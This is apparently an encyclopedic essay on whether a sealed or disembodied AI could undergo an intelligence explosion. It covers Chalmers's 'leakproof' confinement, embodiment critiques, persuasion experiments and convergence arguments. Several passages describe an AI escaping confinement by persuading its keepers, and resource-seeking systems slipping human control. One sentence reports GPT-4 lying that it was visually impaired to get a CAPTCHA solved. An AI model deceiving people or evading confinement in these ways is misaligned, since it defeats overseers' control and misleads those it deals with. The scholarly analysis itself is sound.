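# Embodiment and closed-world objections to a purely computational intelligence explosion

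## The intelligence explosion argument and the ways a system can be closed

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence to far above the human level, in which each generation of artificial intelligence (AI) designs a more intelligent successor. The idea dates from the 1960s, but for decades people discussed it mostly outside universities, in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. Philosophers began to examine it closely around 2010. Some critics argue that a machine cannot become superintelligent inside a sealed computer, because intelligence grows only through exchange with something outside it. For some of them that something is a body and its surroundings, and for others it is fresh data, a source of goals, more hardware or a laboratory. An argument about one of these may not apply to the others.

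### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

The statistician I. J. Good published the original argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity. The machines it designed could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

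The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, turned Good's paragraph into premises and a conclusion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "singularity" as another name for the intelligence explosion and defines three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion, and he attaches the proviso "absent defeaters" to each of the four:

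1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So the world will have AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades, a slower timetable than many advocates of the idea expected.

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by appealing to brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will in time be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the result will count as AI. The second premise depends on AI coming from a method that people can improve, such as machine learning. Brain emulation alone doesn't meet this condition, because a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than a rough one that works.

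The third premise contains Good's reasoning. Suppose the first AI+ exceeds its creator's intelligence by a margin δ, and every system in the line can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ. After enough generations, intelligence passes any given level, including AI++. This supposition depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold after 49 generations. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a gain of 10% leads only to a gain of 5%, then 2.5% and so on, and the series never gets more than about 21% above its starting point. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but doubts that they will be a problem, because small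 differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design. His example is the difference between Alan Turing and an average person.

Chalmers's conclusion that there will be an intelligence explosion is qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers distinguishes motivational defeaters, where nobody wants to build the successor or somebody prevents it, from situational ones, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. He does not count everything that might prevent an explosion as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. But he concedes that resource shortages are a borderline case. One can describe a machine without enough hardware as having a capacity it cannot exercise or as lacking the capacity.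 So showing that hardware will run short does not clearly refute the argument, because under the first description the shortage is a defeater, which the conclusion already allows for.

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, a rapid rise in how fast computations run. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that AIs running on the newest processors do the designing. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years if there were no physical limits, though in practice there would be. A faster machine is not necessarily more intelligent, and Chalmers stipulates that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence.

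Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence. It works for any capacity that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming ability. Its significance then depends on which other capacities rise with that one. Chalmers calls this a substantive open question, though he suspects that enough of them will rise. Successive systems could become better at programming without becoming better at physics, for example, and several of the closed-world objections concern this kind of gap.

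### The sealed virtual world

None of the three premises mentions a sealed computer. Chalmers introduces the sealing later in the paper, as a safety measure. An AI with a robot body could compete with people for space and energy, or injure them, so he proposes that researchers first create AI and AI+ in virtual worlds, simulated environments that run inside a computer. The systems could do as they liked there without acting on the physical world, while researchers watched them and decided whether they were benign enough to let out. He calls the ideal form of this a "leakproof singularity" and allows that in principle many generations of systems might follow one another inside it, up to AI++.

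Chalmers then retracts much of this ideal. A virtual world is useless to people unless they can observe it, and observing it lets out information that affects them. An AI++ that could talk to its keepers would persuade them to release it. Even one that had only read human texts could model human psychology well enough to act in ways that led its observers to release it. Keepers must therefore stop information from getting in as well as systems from getting out. Chalmers's maxims include "Create AI in virtual worlds", "Minimize input" and "No red pills", where a red pill is any action inside the simulation that lets its taker leave, as in the film *The Matrix*. He thinks confinement would almost certainly fail against an AI++ but might hold for a time against early AI and AI+.

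The rule about input is what exposes the proposal to the critics. It asks researchers to raise a mind on as little news of the physical world as they can manage. (The companies that now train language models on enormous quantities of human writing do the reverse.)

Chalmers acknowledges part of the difficulty, noting that the computer hosting a virtual world limits the speed and capacity of everything in it, so the systems inside can amplify their own intelligence only up to a point. Simulating an entire physical world would take enormous processing power. A less demanding design gives the virtual world a simple physics and runs the minds as separate programs, but inhabitants who looked inside their simulated heads would then find no brains. They could not study or improve their own thinking unless the designers gave them special access to it. He concludes that an explosion within a virtual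 world "may be limited", at least while the people outside are short of computing power.

This did not trouble Chalmers. Researchers could study early systems without worrying about an explosion, and if they liked what they found, they could lower the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later connecting the systems to physical bodies and to their own code. The virtual world in this plan is a temporary safeguard, and most of any explosion would come after the barriers are lowered. An argument that nothing can explode in a sealed world therefore challenges a possibility that Chalmers raised and partly withdrew. It does not undermine his three premises unless the critic also shows that the barriers will stay up or that lowering them would not help an explosion occur.

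### The symposium of 2012

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published Chalmers's paper, gave two special issues to responses from philosophers, AI researchers, physicists, novelists and others. The guest editor, Uziel Awret, recalls in his *Introduction* (2012) that he and Chalmers came up with the plan at a consciousness conference in Tucson. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered the 26 contributions and sorted their authors by attitude to the claim that an explosion is likely. He counted about four wholehearted supporters, including the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, about eleven who were sympathetic, and three who were mildly sceptical. About seven were wholehearted sceptics, including Francis Heylighen, who works in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things.

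Heylighen and Hutter both doubt that an intelligence explosion could happen in a sealed world, but their reasons have almost nothing in common. Heylighen (2012), in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, holds that intelligence depends on rich sensory and motor exchange with an outside world. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees with nearly everything in Chalmers's paper but argues that a virtual world may speed up without its inhabitants noticing any gain in intelligence. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that nobody in the symposium took up the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that the success of his argument might depend largely on it.

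### Five kinds of closure

Calling a system closed is vague unless we specify what it is cut off from, and at least five possibilities matter here. In the table, effectors are devices through which a system acts, such as a robot arm, and compute is the computing power available for running, training or experimenting with AI systems.

| The system has | Example | What the same system may still have |
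|---|---|---|
| No sensors or effectors | A weather-forecasting program without instruments of its own | Fresh measurements that people send it every hour |
| No new observations | A chess program that plays only itself | More computers to play on |
| No outside source of goals or feedback | A society of programs in which each generation sets the goals of the next | Cameras, robots and laboratories |
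| Fixed compute | A robot that keeps the processor it left the factory with | A body, and a world to act on |
| No physical experiments | A program that analyses the images from a telescope | New observations every night |

People who say that a closed system can improve usually have a chess program in mind. It gets better without learning anything about the world beyond the rules of chess. Hutter gives the simpler example of tic-tac-toe, which programs easily learn to play perfectly through repeated games against themselves. But such programs do get feedback, because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw under rules that people wrote beforehand. Someone outside the system supplied the goal once, and the program can check its play against that goal millions of times without further human input. Without those rules, it is hard to say what playing better would mean.

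The question is less clear for machines that set their own goals. Hutter asks who would provide a superintelligence's rewards, and how. People might choose the goals of the first systems, but he expects them to lose control as those systems build others. Programs that sought computing resources would then outcompete those that did not, until the society consisted mainly of resource-seekers. Such a society might control every telescope and factory on Earth, so it would be closed only in the sense that nobody outside it helped decide what counted as success.

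A simulation cannot produce more of the compute it runs on. Hutter notes that the inhabitants of a virtual world with fixed computational resources could not build themselves faster computers, however clever they became, because anything they built would run on the hardware that already runs them. More compute has to come from factories in the physical world. In the scenario he describes, the insiders supply the blueprints and machines outside do the manufacturing. That world is no longer sealed against action, because its designs change what happens outside. Alternatively, people outside could add the hardware on their own initiative, and the insiders would never know.

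The last row of the table distinguishes observation from experiment. Astronomers regularly make new observations but can hardly ever experiment on what they observe, and a program fed by their telescopes is in the same position. A program confined to a simulation is more limited. Hutter lists the discovery of new physics among the things that would be harder or impossible in a virtual world. Isolated inhabitants who understood the computation they ran on would already have a theory of everything, but it would describe the laws of the simulation rather than those of the world outside it.

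If a critic proved that no mind can develop without a body, the robot in the table would meet that condition, but its processor would still limit what it could compute. If the proof were instead that no system with fixed compute can improve forever, it would not apply to the chess program as long as someone kept buying it computers, even though the program has no body and has never observed anything. A program without effectors can still experiment if a laboratory is willing to run the experiments it proposes, in which case the system is open through the people who run them.

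Chalmers used a distinction of this kind against another sceptic, Selmer Bringsjord. Bringsjord had argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class, one able to solve problems that no ordinary computer can. Chalmers answered that the theory rules this out only for a system that draws on nothing except its internal resources and its digital inputs and outputs. An AI able to observe and manipulate physical processes might use them to do what it could not compute, if nature contains processes that no ordinary computer can compute. It is doubtful that such processes exist, but the logical point holds either way, because a limit on what computation can do alone does not imply the same limit on a computer that can also manipulate the physical world.

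The leakproof world that Chalmers described is closed in nearly all of these ways. Its inhabitants cannot act on the physical world or experiment on it, and their keepers let them learn as little about it as possible. The designers may choose the inhabitants' first values, but the ban on communication makes those values hard to correct later. Compute is the exception, since the keepers can add machines or, as Chalmers suggests, slow the simulation's clock. It is less clear whether the inhabitants lack sensors and effectors. They have none in the physical world, but they may have simulated eyes and hands, and many simulated objects to handle. Chalmers thinks that such a simulated environment could be enough for intelligence, given the computing power to run it, but Heylighen thinks that it could not.

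## Whether intelligence needs a body and a world

Heylighen argues that brains evolved to help animals choose their movements, since an animal that chooses badly starves or gets eaten. Abstract reasoning, at which computers excel, evolved late and still depends on the older machinery for perceiving and acting. This view, known as embodied and situated cognition, holds that intelligence consists in, or depends on, continuously sensing and acting in an environment.

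His argument against the sealed computer runs as follows:

1. Brains evolved to control action in the world.
2. Intelligence is therefore an ongoing process of correction. An agent acts, senses how far the result deviates from its goal, and acts again to reduce the deviation, over a channel that carries a great deal of information in both directions.
3. A program sealed inside a computer has no such channel.
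4. So it can be at best an expert system, a store of facts and rules that answers questions within limits its makers foresaw.

Reaching for a cup is an example of what he means by correction. A person starts the movement, sees her hand drifting to the left and adjusts it, several times before she touches the cup, rather than computing the whole path of her arm in advance. Because she can correct so quickly, she doesn't need a good plan and can cope with a table that wobbles, whereas a program with no view of the table would have to predict the wobble.

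Heylighen's argument depends almost entirely on its second step, which can be read in three ways. It could mean that a body is part of what intelligence is, so a system without one can only imitate intelligence (the constitutive thesis). It could mean that a system needs a body to acquire intelligence but might keep the intelligence afterwards, as a person who becomes paralysed does (the acquisition thesis). Or it could mean only that a body is useful, because a system without one learns more slowly or knows less about some things. In that case, more computing power or better algorithms might make up for a sealed AI's lack of a body, so Heylighen's conclusion needs one of the two stronger theses.

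### Knowledge, sensors and values

Most of his evidence concerns how systems get their knowledge. One example is Cyc, a project the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984 to give computers common sense. Its staff typed in everyday knowledge as logical statements, such as that people stay dead once they die. After decades, Cyc still fell far short of ordinary common sense. This is unsurprising on the embodied view, which holds that people learn little of what they know as statements. A child, for example, learns what happens to a full glass on a tilted tray by carrying one.

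IBM's Watson used a huge collection of text to find its answers when it beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Heylighen argues that this is not a counterexample, because Watson relied on descriptions written by people who had experienced the world. An AI could try to get its own experience, but he points out that good sensors and effectors are hard to build. A program can copy itself in seconds, whereas building a robot hand as sensitive as a human one takes materials, motors and a lot of trial and error.

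Heylighen's argument about values is separate from his argument about knowledge. He uses "values" to mean whatever makes a system treat things as good or bad, or as worth its attention at all. Any set of facts permits endlessly many valid inferences, nearly all of them pointless, and a reasoner without values cannot tell which ones matter. Evolution gave animals hunger, pain and curiosity, because animals without them left fewer descendants, and experience then refined these into more specific preferences. A sealed program has neither evolution nor experience to give it values, and Heylighen also uses this point to argue that self-improvement in isolation would level off.

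### Building the world in

Chalmers replied briefly that Heylighen expressed scepticism without engaging the premises of the argument for an explosion, and he denied that anything in those premises equates intelligence with information-processing. If intelligence requires a body and a culture, he wrote, "AI can simply build them in". Engineers could put the AI in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems. They could also simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural surroundings. He allowed that this would take more resources. He added a century to his rough timetable for emulation to cover embodiment and interaction with an environment, and still arrived at AI within centuries.

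Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, took a similar position in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Their case for an intelligence explosion did not assume that early AIs would be disembodied, so they did not accept arguments against disembodied AI as objections to their case.

Both replies counter the claim that machines cannot become superintelligent by granting that a mind may need an environment. This is a problem for the leakproof virtual world. If that world has to contain a culture rich enough to raise a mind in, the designers must either simulate a population of other minds, which would take a great deal of computation, or copy a human culture into it. A copied culture would teach the inhabitants human psychology, which the maxim "Minimize input" was meant to keep from them.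 Making the simulated world richer to answer Heylighen's objection would therefore make it less secure.

Chalmers dealt with values in the same way. The only reason he found in Heylighen for thinking that an AI would lack values was that values depend on rich surroundings, and he replied that an AI with such surroundings would escape the problem. This reply is inadequate because, in Heylighen's account, the environment shaped values by killing the animals that had the wrong ones. Rich surroundings alone do not make a robot care about anything. Designers can give it goals, but then its values come from the designers, who got theirs in the way Heylighen describes.

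### Bodies that make themselves

Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, make this point against robotics in general. A phone's makers can program it to send increasingly urgent reminders as its battery runs down, but the phone is unharmed if nobody charges it today and will work just as well tomorrow. An organism, by contrast, falls apart if it stops feeding itself. For Beaulieu and Kriegman, embodiment is the continual work of building and maintaining a body that could otherwise disintegrate, so having a body or moving it through space is not enough. They argue that choosing an arm's next movement does not differ in principle from choosing the next word of a sentence, and that robots and language models both turn specified inputs into specified outputs under rules they cannot change. They conclude that a program with no ability to move might, under the right conditions, be more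 embodied than a robot that walks and talks.

They also describe a machine that came closer to what they want. The cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal circuits in a chemical solution and supplied more energy to the parts whose circuits responded usefully to vibration. The circuits became sensitive to sound, though nobody had designed them to. An image classifier, by contrast, will never become sensitive to temperature unless an engineer adds that ability, even if it would help with classifying images.

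The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger defends the constitutive thesis outright. His *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) names three differences between organisms and algorithms. One is that organisms manufacture themselves, which biologists call autopoiesis. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and lipids, which assemble into enzymes and membranes that maintain the conditions metabolism needs. Jaeger argues that this gives every organism a first goal, to stay alive, that nobody assigned to it, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from someone else.

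His second difference concerns hardware and software. Engineers separate the two as cleanly as they can, so that any program will run on any machine. In a cell they are inseparable, because the genome codes for the enzymes that read it, and those enzymes work only after folding in a chemical environment that the whole cell maintains. The third difference is that an algorithm works in a small world of explicit, well-defined data, whereas an organism lives in a large world, where it has to work out what its problems are from scarce and misleading signs.

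Jaeger therefore rejects the option of giving an algorithm a body, because an algorithm in a robot is still an algorithm, whatever cameras and arms the robot has. He grants that programs can simulate some self-producing processes, as researchers have known since John von Neumann's work on cellular automata, but he argues that such a simulation must remain incomplete. He predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

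It is not clear that the argument for an intelligence explosion needs agents in Jaeger's sense, though this objection would be decisive if it did. Chalmers's argument works for any capacity that helps to produce more of itself, and Jaeger accepts that algorithms may outdo people at specific tasks. If designing better AI is such a task, people can supply the goal and the improvement can proceed, whether or not anything in the process is alive. Jaeger's best answer would be that designing AI is a large-world problem, in which the hard part is deciding what is worth trying. That is a claim about what algorithms can do, which experiments can test and his definitions cannot settle.

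A few researchers have treated the conditions for life as a design specification. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) starts from Birhane and McGann's argument that using language requires a body, participation with others, and precariousness, meaning that the speaker's continued existence is at stake. The paper redefines each condition as something engineers can build into an artificial system and inspect, and it counts a system as a linguistic agent only if it meets all three. Disembodied agents that use language strategically don't meet this standard, because they participate in conversation but lack a body and precariousness. Jaeger would presumably object that if engineers build in a risk of shutdown, the goal of avoiding it still comes from outside the system.

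In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) treat survival as just one example of a difficult, long-running goal in a changing environment. In their view, organisms became intelligent because they could not achieve it otherwise, and another goal of comparable difficulty should have the same effect. They also warn against inferring a requirement from the fact that every intelligent agent so far has been an organism. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) makes roughly that inference. It hypothesizes that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for generally intelligent agents, on the grounds that the only agreed examples have bodies and that octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees form a continuous series with humans. This observation supports the hypothesis only weakly. All those examples share a common ancestry, so they also have cells, DNA and much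 else in common, and comparing them doesn't show which of these features intelligence requires.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* allows that language models may already show simulated general intelligence, and suggests that embodiment may be needed for actual general intelligence. That concession seriously weakens the acquisition thesis. If a system can simulate general intelligence well enough to do the work, it has acquired the capacities that matter for an intelligence explosion, and the remaining disagreement is about what to call them.

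### What a text can teach

No system in 2012 gave much reason to doubt the acquisition thesis, but large language models do. They learn by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text, without anyone entering rules about glasses and trays. They converse, translate, write software and explain physics, which goes well beyond what anyone in 2012 meant by an expert system.

Text-only models also pick up some of the structure of things they have never perceived. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) collects several such results. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that these models arrange colour words in a pattern that matches how similar the colours look to people. In 2022 Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, an early large language model, a small text grid and a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north". The model could then use direction words it had not been shown in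 the examples. It could still do so when the experimenters rotated the grid, which preserves the relations between directions, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. This suggests that the model had learned from text how directions relate to each other and was fitting that structure to the grid.

The resemblance to human concepts has limits. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) describes work in which text-only models rated the properties of words. Their ratings were closest to human ratings for properties unrelated to the senses or movement and fell short on sensory and motor properties, as the embodied view would predict. Other failures have no obvious connection with bodies. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that a model may explain the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then get it wrong when using it, making mistakes that a person who understood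 the explanation would not make.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) finds that the concepts inside language models closely match human judgements and brain activity, and concludes that such concepts can arise without grounding in the real world. Although the models had no contact with the world themselves, they learned from text written by people who did. Someone who writes that a kettle was too hot to hold, for example, is reporting what their hand felt. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) argues that if language encodes people's bodily experience, statistical patterns of word use should carry some of it, and a program should be able to recover it.

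Heylighen's remark about Watson therefore applies to language models too. Their knowledge comes from people who touched things, made mistakes, corrected them, and wrote down some of what they learned. Text gives a program indirect contact with the world, much as hourly measurements do for a weather-forecasting program that has no instruments. Heylighen was right about where the knowledge comes from but wrong about how much of it a program could get from text. Intelligence may well need bodies somewhere in its history, even if not every intelligent system needs one.

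This refutes the acquisition thesis as a claim about individual systems, or at least leaves it without good support. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It accepts convergent evidence that human concepts are grounded in sensing and moving, but argues that this evidence does not establish the stronger claim that no disembodied system can be generally intelligent.

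Indirect contact with the world through text still has drawbacks. The text covers only what people noticed and thought worth writing down, and it stops when the training data was collected. If nobody has tried something, the text will not show what would have happened, though a program may be able to infer it.

### Whether a program can learn about people from data

One part of the 2012 exchange now has something close to an experimental test. Chalmers had argued that a superintelligence with access to human texts could model human psychology well enough to get itself released. Heylighen dismissed this because he did not believe a system could come to understand people from data alone, without living among them.

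*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing language models with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament with over a thousand entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, had spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000.

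The models beat every group, and moved opinion 6.0 percentage points further than the debaters did. The gap narrowed to 4.1 points after 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7p compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

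The AI seems to have won largely by making more factual claims, rather than by understanding people well. When the researchers capped its messages at the debaters' usual length and slowed its replies to their usual pace, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The unrestricted model made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, against about 12 for the restricted one. Once Hackenburg and colleagues took the number of claims into account, they detected no difference between human and machine persuaders. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

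Even so, the tie at human speed counts against Heylighen. A program that has never had a body, restricted to about fifty words at a time, persuaded strangers as well as some of the world's best debaters did. Either the program had a working knowledge of what people find convincing, or persuasion at that level doesn't require it, in which case an AI's lack of such knowledge protects the people confining it less than Heylighen supposed.

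The experiments differ greatly from Chalmers's box, however. Participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about policy or charity, and none of them had the job of resisting. When the researchers contacted participants in the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade by supplying information, because earlier experiments on people had found that strategy the most effective. A sealed system would have neither those instructions nor the human writing from which the models learned. The result therefore supports Chalmers's fear about letting information in, but it is little evidence about a mind raised without that information.

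### Contact without a body

Many AI systems in 2026 get more than text, since they can browse the internet, run programs and operate other software. An AI that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and revises the code is doing what Heylighen's second step describes, which is to act on a goal, detect a deviation and correct it. This loop doesn't need a body, though its channel is narrower than an eye and a hand.

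Ma and Narayanan base their case on loops of this kind. They distinguish embodiment (spatial presence in the physical world) from grounding, which gives symbols meaning by connecting them consistently to things outside the symbols. They identify intelligence with four capacities. Prediction, they argue, needs no grounding, and they take the fluency of language models as proof. Motivation does need it, because a system that only manipulates symbols has no reason to prefer one state of affairs to another. Understanding causes requires acting and seeing what changes, and learning from experience requires outside feedback that distinguishes better results from worse. They argue that a digital environment with consistent rules can supply all of this.

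They imagine a language model that runs on a server, keeps its memory in files, writes its own tools and moves around the internet. A human asks it to make a certain amount of money by a certain date. It looks for work it can sell, such as fixing code, compares how much each kind of work brings in, and shifts its effort accordingly. The human moves money, passes identity checks and gets the model onto websites that block automated visitors, but contributes no ideas.

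Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that their answer to the constitutive thesis depends heavily on definitions. Someone who thinks that intelligence includes physical intuition will not accept their list of four capacities, and Ma and Narayanan simply deny that physical intuition is necessary. Their answer to the acquisition thesis is stronger, though in it they grant much of Heylighen's case by accepting that the agent needs an environment that responds to it. The environment they propose is the internet, full of customers, prices and other people's software. They reply to the objection that digital environments carry too little information to stand in for reality by saying that the limit is practical and not one of principle. They also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise from embodiment first, because a consistent simulated world is so hard to build.

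The human helper also matters, because the imagined agent has no body and relies on a person whenever it needs a signature or a face. Real systems have already used people this way. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024) mentions that GPT-4 hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and told the person that it was visually impaired.

### The Global Brain

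Heylighen did expect superhuman intelligence, but from what he calls the Global Brain, a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies that spans the planet. The network does not need to solve the problems on which he thought a sealed AI would fail, because it already has billions of eyes and hands, and its human members bring common sense and values. Computers add exact memory and fast calculation, which people are poor at. Because the members are connected, a problem that one person can't solve can reach someone who can, so the network as a whole has far more knowledge and ability than any single member.

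The idea should have appealed to Chalmers. He and the philosopher Andy Clark had argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind if the owner relies on it as others rely on memory, and a mind that can extend into a notebook can presumably extend into a network.

In her updated version of the Global Brain, the philosopher Susan Schneider expects language models and their successors to connect users, search engines, apps and household devices into one or more global systems that process information and develop goals of their own. People become nodes in such a system when they exchange signals with it, which they can do with just a phone. She calls today's models savants because they far exceed people in some ways and fall well short in others, and she thinks a savant could become superintelligent without ever matching the normal human profile of abilities. In early 2025, she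 was unsure whether a global brain existed yet but thought one was likely within five to ten years.

Her account is less reassuring than Heylighen's, in which people supply the network's purposes. In her account, the goals may emerge from the interaction of many companies' systems, without anyone having chosen them or being able to correct them.

In its general arrangement, the AI of 2026 is closer to Heylighen's Global Brain than to a mind that develops in isolation. It learns from what people have written, developers use people's ratings to adjust its answers, and it acts through websites and sometimes through people hired to do tasks. But Heylighen relied on people to contribute whatever machines could not, and machines can now do more of that work, including persuasion, which he would have assigned to people.

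People are also slow. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while an unrestricted model wrote 294 words in under a second. A network that has to wait for a person at every step improves at roughly that person's speed. Its designers can speed it up by removing people from more steps, but each removal also takes away some of the outside correction that Heylighen thought intelligence needed.

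## Whether self-improvement in isolation levels off

Heylighen also has an argument against the sealed computer that does not depend on bodies. He argues that a process working only on its own output eventually settles into an attractor, a state or cycle of states that it approaches and then never leaves. A program that improves itself without outside input is such a process, so its improvement must end.

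He illustrates this by taking square roots repeatedly. Starting from 100, the results are 10, then about 3.16, 1.78 and 1.33, approaching 1. Starting from 0.01, they rise through 0.1, 0.32 and 0.56, also towards 1. Every positive starting number leads to 1, which is a fixed point, a value that the operation leaves unchanged.

Heylighen's other example is closer to AI. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor, and a good one also rearranges the instructions to run faster. Heylighen imagines a supercompiler that people run on itself. The first pass makes it twice as fast, the second speeds it up by a further factor of 1.3, and the third by 1.1. It is then about 2.9 times as fast as the original. If the improvement keeps shrinking by about two thirds with each pass, the total speed-up never gets much past 3.

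Heylighen made these figures up, but real compilers level off even more abruptly. The maintainers of GCC, a widely used compiler, have it compile itself several times and check that the last two copies are identical. An optimiser must not change what a program does, so optimising a compiler can make it run faster but doesn't change the code it produces.

### When repeated improvement converges

Some processes that work on their own output grow without limit. Repeated squaring takes 100 to 10,000, then to 100 million, and so on. Starting from 0.5, it gives 0.25, then 0.0625, and approaches 0, so the same rule can produce growth or decline depending on the starting value. Heylighen therefore has to show that designing a better AI is more like repeatedly taking square roots than like repeatedly squaring.

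Suppose that each round of self-improvement brings r times the gain of the round before. If the first gain is g, the total is g + gr + gr² + …, which approaches g/(1 − r) when r is below 1 and grows without limit when r is 1 or more. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, r is 0.5. With a first gain of 10 points, the total approaches 100 points if r is 0.9 and 1,000 if r is 0.99. So Heylighen needs a reason to think that r is below 1, and even then he would not know where the limit lies. He concedes that a sealed AI might stop improving only when it is far above human level. Chalmers's conclusion requires growth only up to AI++.

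Shrinking gains do not guarantee a limit, because r can rise towards 1. For example, gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their total eventually passes any number. The growth is slow, and the total takes more than 12,000 rounds to pass 10.

Heylighen expects self-improvement in isolation to level off because a sealed program lacks values, and so presumably has no way to determine which changes to itself are improvements. But this does not explain why his supercompiler levels off, since it can measure improvement by timing itself. It levels off because it runs out of ways to become faster.

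In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) sets out a more general argument for a low r but does not endorse it. On most interesting problems in computer science, the argument goes, equal gains in performance require exponentially more computing power. A system that puts w units of work into improving itself therefore gets back only about log(w). If it reinvests that, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w at 100 and natural logarithms, the results are 4.605, 4.650 and 4.651, so reinvestment adds almost nothing after the first step.

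Against this, Yudkowsky argues that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have become exponentially harder to find. He admits that the argument is greatly oversimplified. It also concerns animals evolving in the open world, so it is weak evidence about self-improvement in a sealed one.

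Yudkowsky introduces the problem with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. The pile's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced, which plays the same role as r. As the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in stages, the neutron level rose and levelled off each time. Then Fermi had the rod pulled out another twelve inches, which brought k to 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down. Anyone who had only the earlier readings would have predicted another plateau. The example shows that a series of plateaus is poor evidence of a permanent limit if someone outside keeps changing the conditions, though Yudkowsky does not claim that minds behave like uranium.

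### Chalmers's answer to McDermott

In the 2012 symposium, the AI researcher Drew McDermott similarly objected that Chalmers's argument is unsound, because a series of improvements reaches a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the last. Chalmers answered that such a series is excluded by his definitions, under which a system counts as the next generation only if it exceeds the previous one by at least the fixed amount δ.

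This answer defends the argument's logic but not its premises. If each generation is better than the last by at least δ, enough generations will reach any level of intelligence, but one can still doubt that the next such generation is possible. Under Chalmers's definitions, McDermott's series of shrinking improvements reaches a generation after which no system can build a successor that is better by δ, which makes the third premise false. Chalmers accepts that critics may question the premise, and says only that the formal point gives them no reason to.

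The proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems can design proportionately more intelligent successors, supports the premise. McDermott doubted that any method of improving AI extends without limit. Chalmers agreed that a single method was unlikely to lead to AI++, but expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods. He contrasted hill-climbing, in which a designer makes small changes and keeps those that help, with "hill-leaping", in which a designer jumps to a distant and better design that no series of small improvements would reach.

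At one of Chalmers's discussions, in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience parodied the intelligence explosion argument in a way that shows how much it depends on the proportionality thesis. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" could train still better teachers, and a teaching explosion would follow. Chalmers thought the parody worth taking seriously as an exercise. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain may lead to diminishing returns. Defenders of Good's argument can reply that designing AI is different, but they need to explain why.

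### Thermodynamics and the sealed computer

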